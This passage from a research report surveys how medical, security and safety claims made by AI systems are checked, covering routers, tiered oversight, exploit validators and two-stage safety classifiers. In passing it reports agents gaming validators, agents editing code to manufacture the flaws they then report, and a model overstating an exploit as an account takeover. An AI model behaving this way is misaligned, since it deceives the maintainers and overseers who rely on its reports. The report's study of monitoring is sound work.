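| Graders | 12 doctors, no known matching by specialty | 149 doctors, matched by specialty |
| Grading | Each answer scored separately | Two answers compared side by side |
| Access | Browser for clinical tools, API for general models | API for all systems |
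| Interests | OpenEvidence alleges that NYU was building a rival product | OpenEvidence supplied the questions, helped plan data collection, ran the survey and paid the graders |
| Winner | General models | OpenEvidence |

Real-POCQi has no OpenEvidence employees among its authors, and the statistician analysed the results without knowing which system was which. However, OpenEvidence controlled who received the survey. It emailed 12,000 doctors, and only 1.2% completed the evaluation, about half of whom had OpenEvidence accounts. Familiarity may have inflated the result, since OpenEvidence led on accuracy by 34 points among account holders, but it still led by 23 points among other doctors.

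In both studies, the questions came from users of the kind of system that won. Doctors learn what a tool is good at and bring it those questions, which may have favored the winner in each study. Oermann told Palmer that NYU's doctors asked short questions and that the OpenEvidence questions were far longer. That seems inconsistent with the 20 randomly chosen examples in the Real-POCQi paper, which are each a single sentence or less.

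The source of the questions is probably not the whole explanation. The Real-POCQi team also had doctors compare answers to 187 questions from HealthBench, and OpenEvidence won again, by 14 points on accuracy and more on the other criteria. In the NYU study, it trailed GPT-5.2 by 25 points on the same benchmark. The samples and model versions differed, but the biggest difference was in the grading. The NYU team used AI judges with OpenAI's scoring guide, while the Real-POCQi team asked doctors which of two answers they preferred. Under a scoring guide, answers earn points only for what the guide lists, whereas doctors comparing two answers can prefer one for any reason, including a familiar style.

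So the choice of graders and criteria can reverse the ranking of the same products. Neither study justifies a general rule about specialists, and the clinical tools did better on NOHARM, a benchmark of harmful medical advice. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a Boston medical centre and took no part in the NYU study, told Spichak that he looks up simple facts such as drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes difficult cases to a general model for a second opinion.

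### Missed emergencies and false alarms

Triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, is closer to a verdict than a doctor's preference between two good answers, because the system has to commit to an answer and can either overestimate or underestimate the urgency. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave OpenEvidence 960 prompts based on 30 clinical scenarios. Other researchers had already used the same test on ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health assistant.

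| | OpenEvidence | ChatGPT Health |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies rated as less urgent than they were | 12.5% | 51.6% |
| Patients who could stay at home, rated as more urgent | 68.0% | 64.8% |

OpenEvidence missed far fewer emergencies and raised about as many false alarms. A validator with these error rates would flag most claims that a patient can safely stay at home, whether or not they were true. It would flag the claim for at least 87.5% of emergencies and for 68% of the patients who could stay at home.

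OpenEvidence missed 25% of emergencies when the prompt described only symptoms, but none when it also included objective clinical data. The added data also reduced its false alarm rate from 78.7% to 57.8%. OpenEvidence declined to give a triage level in 65 of the 960 cases, all of which were non-urgent and described by symptoms alone. A validator could usefully decline to judge some claims too, since those claims could then be sent to a person.

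The comparison with ChatGPT Health is less solid than it appears. A member of OpenAI's health team, whom Kucharski quotes, objected that the missed emergencies came from only two scenarios, with about 85% from one of them. OpenEvidence's advantage may therefore depend on how it handled one or two scenarios. The original test also made ChatGPT Health choose a level after one message. When OpenAI let it reply freely, it asked for more information in over 80% of the worrying cases. ChatGPT Health is also a health product, so the test compares a tool for doctors with a tool for the public rather than a specialist with a generalist.

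### Why a good answerer can be a bad checker

It would be convenient if the system that answers medical questions best were also the best at checking them. Suppose a validator works by answering each question itself and flagging any claim that differs from its own answer. There are 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrong, and each question has one right answer. Systems A and B both get 900 of the questions right:

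| | Own answers right | Wrong claims flagged (of 50) | Sound claims flagged (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 900 | 50 | 100 |
| System B | 900 | 10 | 60 |

None of System A's 100 mistakes are on questions where the claim is wrong, so it catches every wrong claim. System B makes 40 of its mistakes on those questions, each time giving the same wrong answer as the claim, so it accepts 40 wrong claims. Both would get the same exam mark, because an exam doesn't measure how strongly a system's errors correlate with those of whoever made the claims, which is where the two systems differ.

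Many validators read a claim and the reasoning behind it without working out their own answer, and a fluent explanation can persuade them. HuatuoGPT correctly diagnosed 77.5% of the full cases, but as a judge it approved every failed answer for which it gave a valid score. GPT-4o-mini correctly diagnosed 95.0% of the full cases but approved nearly all of the answers that had failed on weighing alternatives. Both models could solve most cases themselves but often missed bad reasoning in the answers they judged.

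Doctors also prefer answers for qualities that do not make a verdict correct. In the Real-POCQi study, OpenEvidence's lead was largest on source quality and smallest on accuracy. Good sources help a validator only if they support the claim. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,979 of OpenEvidence's citations and confirmed none as fabricated, but it did not test whether the cited papers supported what OpenEvidence had written, which a validator has to judge.

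The two large comparisons used OpenEvidence and UpToDate only to supply answers, and general models did all the automated grading. A direct test would give a clinical tool and a general model the same mix of correct and incorrect claims, drawn from systems that a hospital uses, and count flags, approvals and refusals separately. It would also need a fixed rule for whether a refusal counts as a flag. UpToDate declined to answer 19% of the NYU clinicians' queries, and a validator that refuses that often could look very safe or nearly useless, depending on the rule.

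## How does a claim reach the right checker?

A system with several validators needs a router to decide which of them checks each claim. Most published routers send a question to the model expected to answer it best. Very few send claims to validators, so much of the evidence on routing applies here only by analogy.

### From a text to a verdict

Suppose an AI assistant writes this about the boy with the ear infection: "He has a bacterial infection and no penicillin allergy, so give amoxicillin 700 mg twice a day." The system first has to split the sentence into claims about the diagnosis, the allergy and the dose, because each can be right or wrong separately. Each claim has to include the facts needed to check it. For example, a validator can't check "700 mg twice a day" without knowing the drug and the boy's weight. Splitting can also lose a claim. Two drugs can each be at the right dose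 but dangerous together, and no validator will check the combination unless the system lists it as a separate claim.

The router then labels each claim by domain and by stakes, meaning how much harm would follow if a validator accepted the claim and it was wrong. Neither label measures difficulty. The allergy claim is the easiest of the three to check, because someone can look it up, but a mistake could kill the boy. *Brick* (2026) argues that routing by domain fails because difficulty varies so much within a domain. For example, an amoxicillin dose is much harder to check for a child with kidney failure than for a healthy child, though both claims are about paediatric prescribing.

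Next, the router chooses validators. The dose might go to a calculator and a guideline checker, the allergy to a record search, and the diagnosis to a doctor. Designers have to decide in advance what happens when no validator fits. The claim can go to a generalist or a person, or come back marked "unchecked". If the system treats unflagged claims as accepted, unchecked claims will look the same as claims that passed.

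### Fixed rules and model dispatchers

The simplest router is a list of rules, such as "if the claim contains 'mg', send it to the dose checker". Rules are fast and take little compute, and anyone can see why a claim went where it did. They fail when the wording doesn't match the content. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested routers on 26 tasks, each of which belonged on one of four routes, such as calling a tool or running code. A router based on keywords and flags correctly routed all 16 tasks whose flags matched the content, and none of the 10 whose flags were missing or misleading. A language model that read the task descriptions got all 26 right. A simple program that compared the words of each description with sample texts got 24, including all 10 that the rules got wrong. The researchers wrote and labelled the tasks and designed those 10 to defeat the rules, so the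 test doesn't show how often rules fail in ordinary use.

A model can also read the claim and a short description of each validator, then pick one. In *Adaptive Minds*, Shekar and Krishnan (2025) gave a small general model 30 specialists to choose from. It chose an acceptable specialist for 59 of 60 handpicked queries, while keyword matching did so for 19. Some queries had more than one acceptable specialist, which made the task easier.

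The dispatcher still depended on wording. It sent 93–97% of queries to the matching specialist when they contained keywords such as "redact" or "regex". When users asked for a function call without words like "call" or "API", it usually left the query to the general model and sometimes sent it to a database specialist by mistake. Shekar and Krishnan defend leaving such queries to the general model, arguing that people who ask in plain English usually want a plain answer. That argument doesn't apply to validators, because a claim about a drug interaction needs the right checker even if the word "interaction" never appears.

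### A router trained on outcomes

A third kind of router learns from results. *MedRoute* (Vayani, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) trains a router to consult medical specialists one at a time, as a general practitioner refers a patient. The specialists are all the same general model, GPT-4.1-mini, with different role instructions, which is the weakest form of specialisation. The router reads the question, the list of specialists and any opinions so far, then gives each specialist a probability of being consulted next. The chosen specialist adds an opinion to a shared record. When the router decides that no more opinions are needed, a moderator model reads the record and answers the question.

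Nobody knows the ideal sequence of specialists for a question, so the researchers rewarded the router for the final answer:

reward = 0.98^(number of steps) if the answer is right, and 0 if it is wrong

A right answer earns a reward of 0.94 after three steps and 0.82 after ten, which favours short routes. The router tries each question several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average for that question so that easy questions don't dominate.

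The researchers compared the routed team with GPT-4.1-mini alone and with MAM, an earlier system that picks all its specialists at the start.

| Test | GPT-4.1-mini alone | MAM | Routed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (exam questions) | 85.86% | 82.95% | 88.76% |
| PubMedQA (research questions) | 34.50% | 37.30% | 38.60% |
| PMC-VQA (medical images) | 58.60% | 58.15% | 59.28% |
| DeepLesion (CT scans) | 45.42% | 40.05% | 45.52% |
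| PathVQA (pathology images) | 40.59% | 38.37% | 41.30% |

The team beat the single model by 2.9 and 4.1 percentage points on the text questions and by less than one point on the images. On DeepLesion, the gain was about five scans out of 4,736.

Vayani and colleagues ran ablations, changing one part of the system at a time to see what it contributes, but these do not show whether the router's choice of specialists improves accuracy. Changing the router's final layer moved the MedQA score from 40.61% to 42.03%, and changing the model behind the agents moved it from 42.03% to 88.76%. The team that scored 42.03% did worse than a single copy of its underlying model, Medichat-Llama3-8B, a small medical model that scored 45.68% by itself. The researchers did not compare the trained router with a random choice of specialists, or with asking one model the same number of times. The gains may therefore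 come from asking repeatedly rather than from the router's choice of specialists.

A router for validators would also need to learn from claims already known to be true or false, which are easier to find in security than in AI safety.

Results from commercial routers, which choose among general models mainly to save money, are another reason for caution. In *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided*, Wang, White and colleagues (2026) tested six of these routers in 14 configurations. None beat a random choice between two well-chosen models at the same average cost, and the worst trailed it by 10.5 points. One cause was that a model that did better on one kind of task usually did better on the others too, so there was little to gain from matching tasks to models. Validators with their own tools and documents may differ more in their strengths.

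Routers also tend to miss the right model when few models can answer a query, which is when good routing would be most valuable. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) reports that two routing methods were right only 24.6% and 23.2% of the time on queries that at most three of the available models answered correctly.

### Tiers that pass hard cases upward

A tiered system gives every case a first check and passes the difficult or dangerous ones to a higher level. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built one for medical safety from general models with role instructions. One model reads the case and lists the expertise required, such as a pharmacist or an ethicist. Another assigns agents with those roles to tiers, with up to three in tier 1, two in tier 2 and one in tier 3. Each agent reports a risk level, its confidence, its reasoning and whether the case should go up. If any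 agent recommends escalation, the case is sent to the next tier, which can refuse it. Tier 2 accepted 85.0% of the cases sent to it, and tier 3 accepted 70.1%. A final agent reads everything and makes the decision.

The researchers used five benchmarks, covering unethical medical requests, prompts designed to provoke bad medical answers, health questions, ethical choices in triage and images meant to trick a model. Most test whether a system responds safely, not whether it can judge someone else's claim. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old Google model, the tiered system beat ten other methods on four of the five benchmarks, by 0.5 to 8.2 points. It cost about six times as much as asking the model once and took 19 seconds instead of 4.

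The ablations suggest that the first tier matters most. Removing its agents hurt performance most, although it also had the most agents to remove. Putting the strongest models in tier 1 and the weakest in tier 3 worked about as well as using the strongest everywhere, while the reverse order was less safe. This goes against the usual instinct to screen with a weaker model and save the best one for hard cases. Strong models probably help most in tier 1 because a case wrongly cleared there never reaches the later tiers. If tier 1 escalates 80% of wrong claims and tier 2 catches 95% of those, the system catches at most 76%, however good tier 3 is.

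No ablation tests the router on its own, and Kim and colleagues say that how it handles ambiguous or new cases needs more testing. In one comparison, a single model that played all the tiers in one prompt performed nearly as well as the full system.

The system referred cases to a human more often when its agents were confident, mostly when they rated the risk as high or critical. So it seems to have escalated because of risk rather than doubt, which is sensible because a confident model can be wrong. In a trial with 20 triage cases, doctors' feedback raised the number it got right from 8 to 12.

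### Every validator on every claim

Designers can avoid routing by running every validator on every claim and flagging the claim if any validator flags it. Every claim then reaches its specialist, but false alarms accumulate. If ten validators each wrongly flag 5% of sound claims and their errors are independent, they will together flag 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, of sound claims. Correlated errors would lower this figure, to 5% if all ten validators made the same mistakes.

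Counting only flags from validators in the claim's own domain would remove most false alarms, but something has to identify that domain, which is the routing problem again. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (Mars, 2026) proposes consulting several specialists and treating disagreement among them as a warning that the input lies at the edge of their fields.

### What misrouting costs

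Suppose a specialist catches 90% of wrong claims in its domain and 60% outside it, while a generalist catches 80% everywhere. Assume also that the two raise false alarms equally often, whatever the domain. If a share r of wrong claims reaches the right specialist and the rest go to a wrong one, routing catches:

0.9r + 0.6(1 − r) = 0.6 + 0.3r

This is more than 0.8 only when r is above two thirds.

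| Wrong claims that reach the right specialist | Caught with routing (of 1,000) | Caught by the generalist (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 750 | 800 |
| Two thirds | 800 | 800 |
| 80% | 840 | 800 |
| 95% | 885 | 800 |
| 100% | 900 | 800 |

The threshold rises quickly as general models improve. If the generalist caught 88%, routing would have to send more than 93% of wrong claims to the right specialist. The threshold also rises if specialists are worse outside their domains. If they caught nothing there, the original threshold would rise from 67% to 89%.

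Routing is much safer when claims with no clear specialist go to the generalist. The right specialist catches 10 percentage points more false claims than the generalist, while a wrong specialist catches 20 points fewer. Routing therefore catches more than the generalist alone whenever correct referrals outnumber wrong ones by more than two to one. If 60% of false claims go to the right specialist, 5% to a wrong one and 35% to the generalist, the system catches 85% of them.

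A router's published accuracy may not be the right figure to use for r, because r covers only wrong claims, and sometimes the error hides the claim's domain. If an assistant mistakes a blood thinner for a vitamin, its claim will look like nutrition advice. The assumption about false alarms also matters, because a specialist that flags everything unfamiliar would catch nearly every error outside its domain but also reject most of the sound claims there.

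### Claims that span domains

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate. The claim "the software flaw in this pump cannot harm a patient" needs both a security validator and a medical one, like the earlier claim about an insulin pump. The security validator might find that an attacker could raise the rate from 2 to 20 ml an hour. That would hardly matter for an adult receiving saline. But if the pump contains morphine at 1 mg per ml, the patient would get 20 mg an hour instead of 2, which could stop the breathing of someone not used to opioids.

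The medical validator needs the security validator's result, so running the two side by side isn't enough. The system has to split the claim into linked steps and pass each answer to the next step. MedRoute's design would suit this because its router reads earlier opinions before it picks the next specialist, but the researchers tested it only on medical questions. Kim and colleagues' tiered system fixes its team at the start. If the recruiting model identified only a software problem, the system couldn't add a pharmacist agent later.

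Linked checks also pass on mistakes. If three steps are each right 90% of the time and fail independently, all three are right only 73% of the time. Chen and colleagues planted faults in chains of arithmetic steps carried out by a Claude model. The model recovered every time a tool failed, by doing the sum by hand, but it never recovered when information from earlier in the chain was corrupted, and retrying reproduced the error. A security validator that reports a rate without its units could cause the same problem, so it should pass on its evidence as well as its verdict, and someone should check that the next validator has read it correctly.

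### Dangers that the router cannot see

The claim "Ibuprofen 400 mg is fine for your knee pain" is dangerous if the patient takes lithium, because ibuprofen can raise lithium in the blood to toxic levels. The claim doesn't mention lithium, so a router that reads only the claim will probably label it low-stakes. Such omissions are likely to be common in medicine. *Beyond Agreeable Chatbots* describes patients' questions as often incomplete, ambiguous and dependent on context.

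Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict how hard a query would be. Ten times more training data did not improve its predictions on queries from unfamiliar sources. They suspect that the text of a query contains too little information about its difficulty, in which case more training may not help.

Routing works better when the router has the patient's record, or when the type of action sets the stakes, so that any new drug counts as high-stakes however harmless the claim sounds. A hospital can also send a random sample of claims labeled "routine" for a full check. If all 300 claims in a sample are sound, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of routine claims are wrong.

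### Specialists that cannot say "outside my field"

A specialist that receives a misrouted claim should send it back, but a validator that can only accept or reject has no way to do so. Mars argues from research on human experts that expertise can make the problem worse, because experts see familiar patterns in unfamiliar problems and feel no doubt. He expects specialised AI systems to fail in the same way, giving confident, coherent but wrong answers at the edges of their fields. He separates cases where the router picks the wrong specialist from cases where no suitable specialist exists. A better router can fix only the first kind. His paper is theoretical and presents no new data.

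Shekar and Krishnan tested routing on a graduate-level science exam that none of their specialists had trained for, and it scored 20.7 points below the general model alone. They attribute the drop to specialists answering in a format the grader rejected, so it isn't clear that the specialists' reasoning was worse. When the general model consulted the specialists but wrote the final answer itself, the gap shrank to 1.3 points.

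Some narrow tools reject input they can't handle. A dose calculator, for example, returns an error if it gets no weight. A language model can produce a verdict on almost anything, but developers can limit it by adding an "outside my field" verdict and a list of required inputs. They can then test the model by mixing in claims from other domains and counting how many it sends back. With the figures from the misrouting example, a specialist should send back any claim that has less than a two-thirds chance of belonging to its domain, because the generalist would be more likely to catch an error in it.

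## How are security claims validated?

The right validator can often check a security claim by running code, which is an advantage over most medical claims. The typical claim is a report that a program contains a vulnerability, a flaw that lets an attacker do something the program should prevent. These reports go to maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after the software. Security researchers call a report of a flaw that doesn't exist a "false positive". Here it counts as a wrong claim, and a validator that rejects it has flagged it correctly.

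### Why reports need checking

AI models produce plausible security reports faster than maintainers can review them. This happened to curl, a data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), by curl's lead developer, describes a report in which the function, the crash and the debugging session were all invented. The project stopped paying for reports on 1 February 2026.

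The reports then got better, but reviewing them took no less work. Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026) that fabricated reports were no longer a problem and that 15–16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI. However, reports were arriving twice as fast as in 2025, and a well-written wrong report takes longer to reject than an obvious fake. By October he put the time needed at hours to days per report. He also quotes an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000.

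Other maintainers have the same problem. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that anyone can now use a language model to find possible flaws, so the scarce skill is working out which are real. Maintainers of large projects now rank burnout as their top concern, according to a Linux Foundation survey covered in *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026).

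False reports are common partly because vulnerabilities are rare, as Dolan-Gavitt explained in the 2025 talk *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*. With such a low base rate, even a model that judges code very accurately can produce mostly false reports.

### Evidence that a separate program can check

Dolan-Gavitt works at XBOW, a company that builds AI agents for security testing. He found that asking a language model whether a flaw was real let through too many false reports. Allowing the model to run commands didn't solve this. Because of a typing error in its command, one agent read its own password file and mistook it for a server's.

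XBOW's solution was an exploit validator, an ordinary program with no AI in it that checks evidence supplied by the agent reporting a flaw. The agent can adapt its evidence to each target, but the check stays the same. One method is to plant a long random string where an attacker should not be able to read it. An agent that returns the string has almost certainly got in, because nobody could guess it. Another method is to replay the attack. For one type of database flaw, the agent supplies two requests that should delay the server by different amounts, and the validator sends them itself and times the responses.

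Designers have to decide how much proof to demand. To show that an attacker can read any file on a server, an agent could submit a request that returns one well-known file. This is easy to satisfy, but also easy to pass by mistake. A stricter validator could demand a program that fetches whichever file the validator names. That is much harder to fake, but an agent that has found a real flaw may fail to write the program. Suppose 150 of 1,000 reports are real:

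| | Real flaws accepted (of 150) | False reports accepted (of 850) | Share of accepted reports that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser proof | 140 | 85 | 62% |
| Stricter proof | 105 | 4 | 96% |

In this invented example, requiring the stricter proof almost eliminates false reports but misses 35 more real flaws. That trade-off might suit a volunteer with two free hours a week, but probably not a bank checking its own payment system.

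Requiring a working exploit can miss many real flaws. *AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave a team of agents the type and location of 40 known critical flaws in web applications, along with the source code and a running copy of each application. The agents produced a working exploit for 12 of them, though better models would probably manage more. A project that closed every report without an exploit would have rejected the other 28 flaws. *AXE* therefore treats a failed attempt as "unconfirmed" and leaves the report for a person to review.

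Many reports arrive with no proof. *Ulysses* (2026) estimates that about half of a sample of published security advisories lacked a working exploit. It also notes that GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, revised its reward programme in May 2026 to favour reports that include a working exploit.

The validator can also be wrong. Dolan-Gavitt describes three cases where agents satisfied his validator without finding a flaw. In one, the validator was supposed to visit a web page and see whether the agent's script ran there, but it didn't check what kind of address it had received. The agent submitted an address that contained the script itself. Checks that use random strings are harder to cheat, but they can't distinguish a flaw from an intended feature. For example, some home storage devices are designed to let their users read every file.

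People still have to review the validator, but this is much less work than reviewing every report. The system in *Antiproof* (2026) needs one trusted check for each kind of attack and one test environment for each setup. Its developers reviewed the checks both by hand and with language models.

### Validators that read the code

Running an exploit is not always practical, so many validators only read the code. *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) is the largest test of this approach in this report. It started with four conventional scanners, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it. The scanners were run on the OWASP Benchmark, a standard set of 2,740 small Java programs, 1,325 of which do not contain the flaw being tested for. Of those 1,325 programs, 98.3% triggered a false alarm from at least one scanner.

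The researchers then used three language models to classify each alarm as real or false. They ran each model either with a single prompt or inside one of three agent frameworks, software that lets a model open files and run commands over several steps. The table shows how many of the safe programs still had an alarm afterwards.

| Model | Single prompt | Aider | OpenHands | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
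| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 14.3% | 14.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 | 20.4% | 20.3% | 16.3% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11.2% | 13.2% | 15.8% | 13.1% |

The best combination cut false alarms from 98.3% to 6.3%. (The paper's abstract gives the starting figure as "over 92%", which seems to be the size of the drop.) Agents helped Claude a lot and GPT-5 somewhat, but made DeepSeek slightly worse. The researchers looked at 145 programs that DeepSeek judged correctly from a single prompt but wrongly with SWE-agent. In every case the agent called a safe program vulnerable, often because it stopped checking the reported flaw and looked for others.

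A validator must keep real flaws as well as remove false alarms. When tested on programs with real flaws, the best combination wrongly dismissed 314 of 1,411 (22.25%). The rate depended heavily on the type of flaw. It was 1.1% for SQL injection, which lets an attacker slip commands into a database query, but 77.2% for weak encryption and 84.5% for weak hashing (hashing turns data into a fixed-length code).

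A model can find an injection flaw by following the attacker's input through the program, but to recognise weak encryption it has to know which methods are weak and treat their use as a real problem rather than bad style. This is a good argument for specialist knowledge, though a list of banned methods might supply much of it. The validator would still have to check which method the program actually uses. In one test, the code appeared to fall back on a weak method, but a configuration file selected a stronger one.

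The best combination did much better on 50 alarms from five real C and C++ projects, whose flaws developers had fixed after the model's training data ended. It identified 21 of the 22 false alarms and dismissed only one of the 28 real ones. The same model working from a single prompt identified 8 of the false alarms, whether or not it also received every file the agent had opened. So the benefit came from investigating step by step rather than from having more text. But 50 alarms is a small sample, and they covered different types of flaw, so the result doesn't offset the losses on encryption.

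Reading code can work much less well than this. In *VulAgent*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents turn each suspected flaw into a list of conditions and check them against the surrounding code. With GPT-4o, now a very old model, the system still reported flaws in 36.7% of the safe functions in one dataset and 55.4% in another.

Xiong and Zhang's agents almost never tested their conclusions by running the code. In 256 successful cases that the researchers examined, an agent wrote a small test program only four times, and none of those programs ran because the Java compiler was missing.

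### Eighty agents and one test

*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the clearest example of what a test can add. It describes a 31-day search for defects in seven targets, including security libraries, compilers and the C++ language standard. One person ran this field study, choosing the targets, directing the agents and changing the method along the way.

In the final version, every suspected flaw goes through four stages. In the first, one agent argues that the flaw is real and two others try to disprove it without seeing the first agent's reasoning. The second is similar, with two agents arguing for the flaw and three against. The third requires a test that demonstrates the flaw, and in the fourth, a model from a different family criticises the finding.

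The agents made their worst mistake before the test was compulsory. While examining OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, they thought they had found a "padding oracle", a flaw that lets an attacker work out a secret by sending many malformed messages and comparing the program's responses. More than 80 agents worked on OpenSSL, and all ten that reviewed this finding confirmed it.

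A new agent that had not seen the earlier discussion then compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases. The program returned identical values in both cases that used a wrong key, so an attacker would learn nothing. The other agents had all assumed that a message with valid padding, the filler that brings it up to a standard length, would give the program the real key. The original message does, but an altered message that happens to have valid padding produces a wrong key, which fails a later check in the same way as invalid padding. The ten reviewers added little because they shared this assumption.

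Agents can also be wrong when they unanimously reject a finding. They found a possible flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, but all agreed not to report it because triggering it seemed to need a 174 MB file that an attacker had no plausible way to deliver. Agarwal overrode them. An agent with a different task, searching through possible input sizes, found a 4.8 KB trigger. The flaw is now listed as CVE-2026-41254 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

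A test for a leak in wolfSSL, another encryption library, seemed to prove the flaw, but it had detected a calculation in the test program itself. Agarwal then added a rule that a test must measure the target's behaviour and not its own. Three agents working on wolfSSL also misread the byte order in a specification in the same way. A stronger agent, which started without their conclusions, caught the mistake by reading.

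Overall, the agents rejected about 79% of some 171 suspected flaws. This rate doesn't measure accuracy, because a system that rejected everything would score 100%. The flaws they accepted led to four catalogued vulnerabilities, which shows that the process can find real flaws. But Agarwal did not test the stages separately, so nobody can tell which mattered most. Nobody knows how many real flaws the agents rejected either, though they rejected at least one, the lcms2 flaw, which is known only because a person overrode the verdict.

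### How Cloudflare and the Ethereum Foundation check findings

Some organisations now run similar checks on a large scale. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Two other organisations have explained their methods in more detail.

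Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes how the internet infrastructure company scans its own code. Agents called hunters look for flaws, and before reporting one, a hunter must state who the attacker is and what protection the attack breaks. This removes findings such as "someone who can write to the database can write to the database". Ordinary code then checks that the files cited in the report exist, and a separate validator tries to disprove the claim.

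Cloudflare doesn't let the validator file its own findings, because its only job is to try to disprove the hunter's claim. Xiong and Zhang's DeepSeek results suggest why this helps, since that agent became a worse judge when it looked for other flaws. Each confirmed finding must also include a test that runs on the original code. Cloudflare added this requirement because agents sometimes edited the code to make their exploit work and then reported the flaw they had created.

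A second system, built on a different model, removes duplicates and checks whether each flaw matters in the software Cloudflare runs. Of 20,799 raw findings, about 12,057 passed the first validation. Findings from another scanner brought the total to 13,841. The second system removed 5,442 duplicates and set aside 1,154 findings that were low-risk or filed against the wrong code, which left 7,245 for engineers to fix.

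Cloudflare also reports that the share of findings rejected at the first validation fell from 40% to 11%, and attributes the fall to better background information for the hunters. That may be right, but a more lenient validator would produce the same fall. A better measure would be how often engineers reject the findings that reach them.

The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Ethereum blockchain, has a simple rule. According to Baxevanis (2026), in *The triage is the product*, a suspected flaw does not count as a finding until someone who didn't write the test can run it against the real code and see the failure. He lists three ways in which tests often pass for the wrong reason:

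- The program crashes only in a version built for debugging, and the released version carries on normally.
- The test feeds a function a value that no attacker could get that far, because earlier checks would reject it.
- A mathematical proof about the code is valid, but the statement it proves is trivial or weaker than the one that matters.

For each finding that survives, the team asks whether an attacker could reach the flaw in a normal setup, and how the cost of the attack compares with the damage. A person makes the final decision. Baxevanis also warns that agents are bad at finding flaws that appear only after a series of individually valid steps. To find these, he has agents suggest sequences of steps and uses a conventional testing program to run them.

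He doesn't publish the share of findings that survive, because it would depend more on the target than on the method. Cloudflare's figures may also depend more on the target.

### What a test can and cannot settle

A good test can settle whether a particular input makes a particular version of a program do a particular thing, but not whether that behaviour counts as a vulnerability. In November 2026, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities, each with a program to reproduce it. As Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers accepted five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and said three were not bugs at all. They said the remaining one had the problem backwards, and that its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it warned about. The project had recently raised its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities, so it might have accepted more of the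 45 a year earlier, even though the test results would have been the same.

Severity ratings also need checking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) covers 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that its Mythos Preview model had rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, found that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% deserved one of those two ratings. Agarwal's agents also lowered the severity score in eight of the nine cases where Agarwal compared scores. A test on one machine shows little about severity, which depends on who can reach the flaw, what else protects the system and how people use the software.

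A report can also claim more than the test showed. *Beyond Automation* (2026) studied human security testers who worked with language models. In one case, the model described a suspected password-reset flaw as an account takeover, although nobody had reset a password or logged in. Another tester working on the same flaw told the model to state that the exploit was incomplete, and the submitted report included that statement. A validator should therefore check both that the test passed and that the wording of the claim matches the result.

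No test can show that a program has no vulnerabilities. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg describes a scan from May that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, of which his team accepted one. Curl had more flaws than the scan found. By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities since the start of the year, and more reports had arrived even while Stenberg was writing about the scan. Cloudflare doesn't claim to know what share of flaws its system misses, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in its code. It tracks whether repeated scans of the same code find new ones, and they still do.

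## How are claims about safety validated?

People call both single answers and whole AI systems "safe", but the two claims need different checks. Before a user sees an answer about a virus, a validator can judge whether that answer is safe to send. The claim that a whole system is safe enough to release rests largely on argument and indirect evidence.

Chatbot developers check individual answers on a very large scale. Whenever a chatbot replies, its developer is claiming, usually implicitly, that the reply is safe to send, so blocking a reply counts as flagging that claim.

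### Topic first, policy second

OpenAI describes a two-stage monitor in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. The first stage is a fast classifier that sends anything related to biological and chemical hazards or to cybersecurity to the second stage, whether or not it looks dangerous. The second stage is a slower model that reasons through a detailed policy to identify which category of threat, if any, the reply belongs to, and blocks high-risk replies.

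The first stage should never send a question about train times to the second. It might send on a question about how flu vaccines work, but the second stage should allow it. A request for help with a failing experiment on a respiratory virus would reach the second stage, which restricts such help for ordinary users. Vetted researchers can apply for looser limits, so the right verdict depends partly on who is asking.

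*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Anthropic. A flag from the first stage only triggers a second check, so the system can tolerate many false alarms at the first stage. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. The first-stage model was a third the size of the second but used about 77% of the compute, because it processed all the traffic. The researchers set the first stage to flag the vast majority of known attacks, to keep attacks from getting past it.

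They also found that a validator should read the reply together with the request, because some harmful replies look harmless on their own. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against an older system that checked requests and replies separately, and two in 226,000 attempts against one that read them together. The second system's rate was less than half the first's, but with only two weaknesses found, the difference could easily be chance.

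### How well do the monitors work?

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's monitor on deliberately difficult cases that experts had confirmed. The table gives its sensitivity.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Checking requests | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Checking replies | 89.7% | 79.8% |
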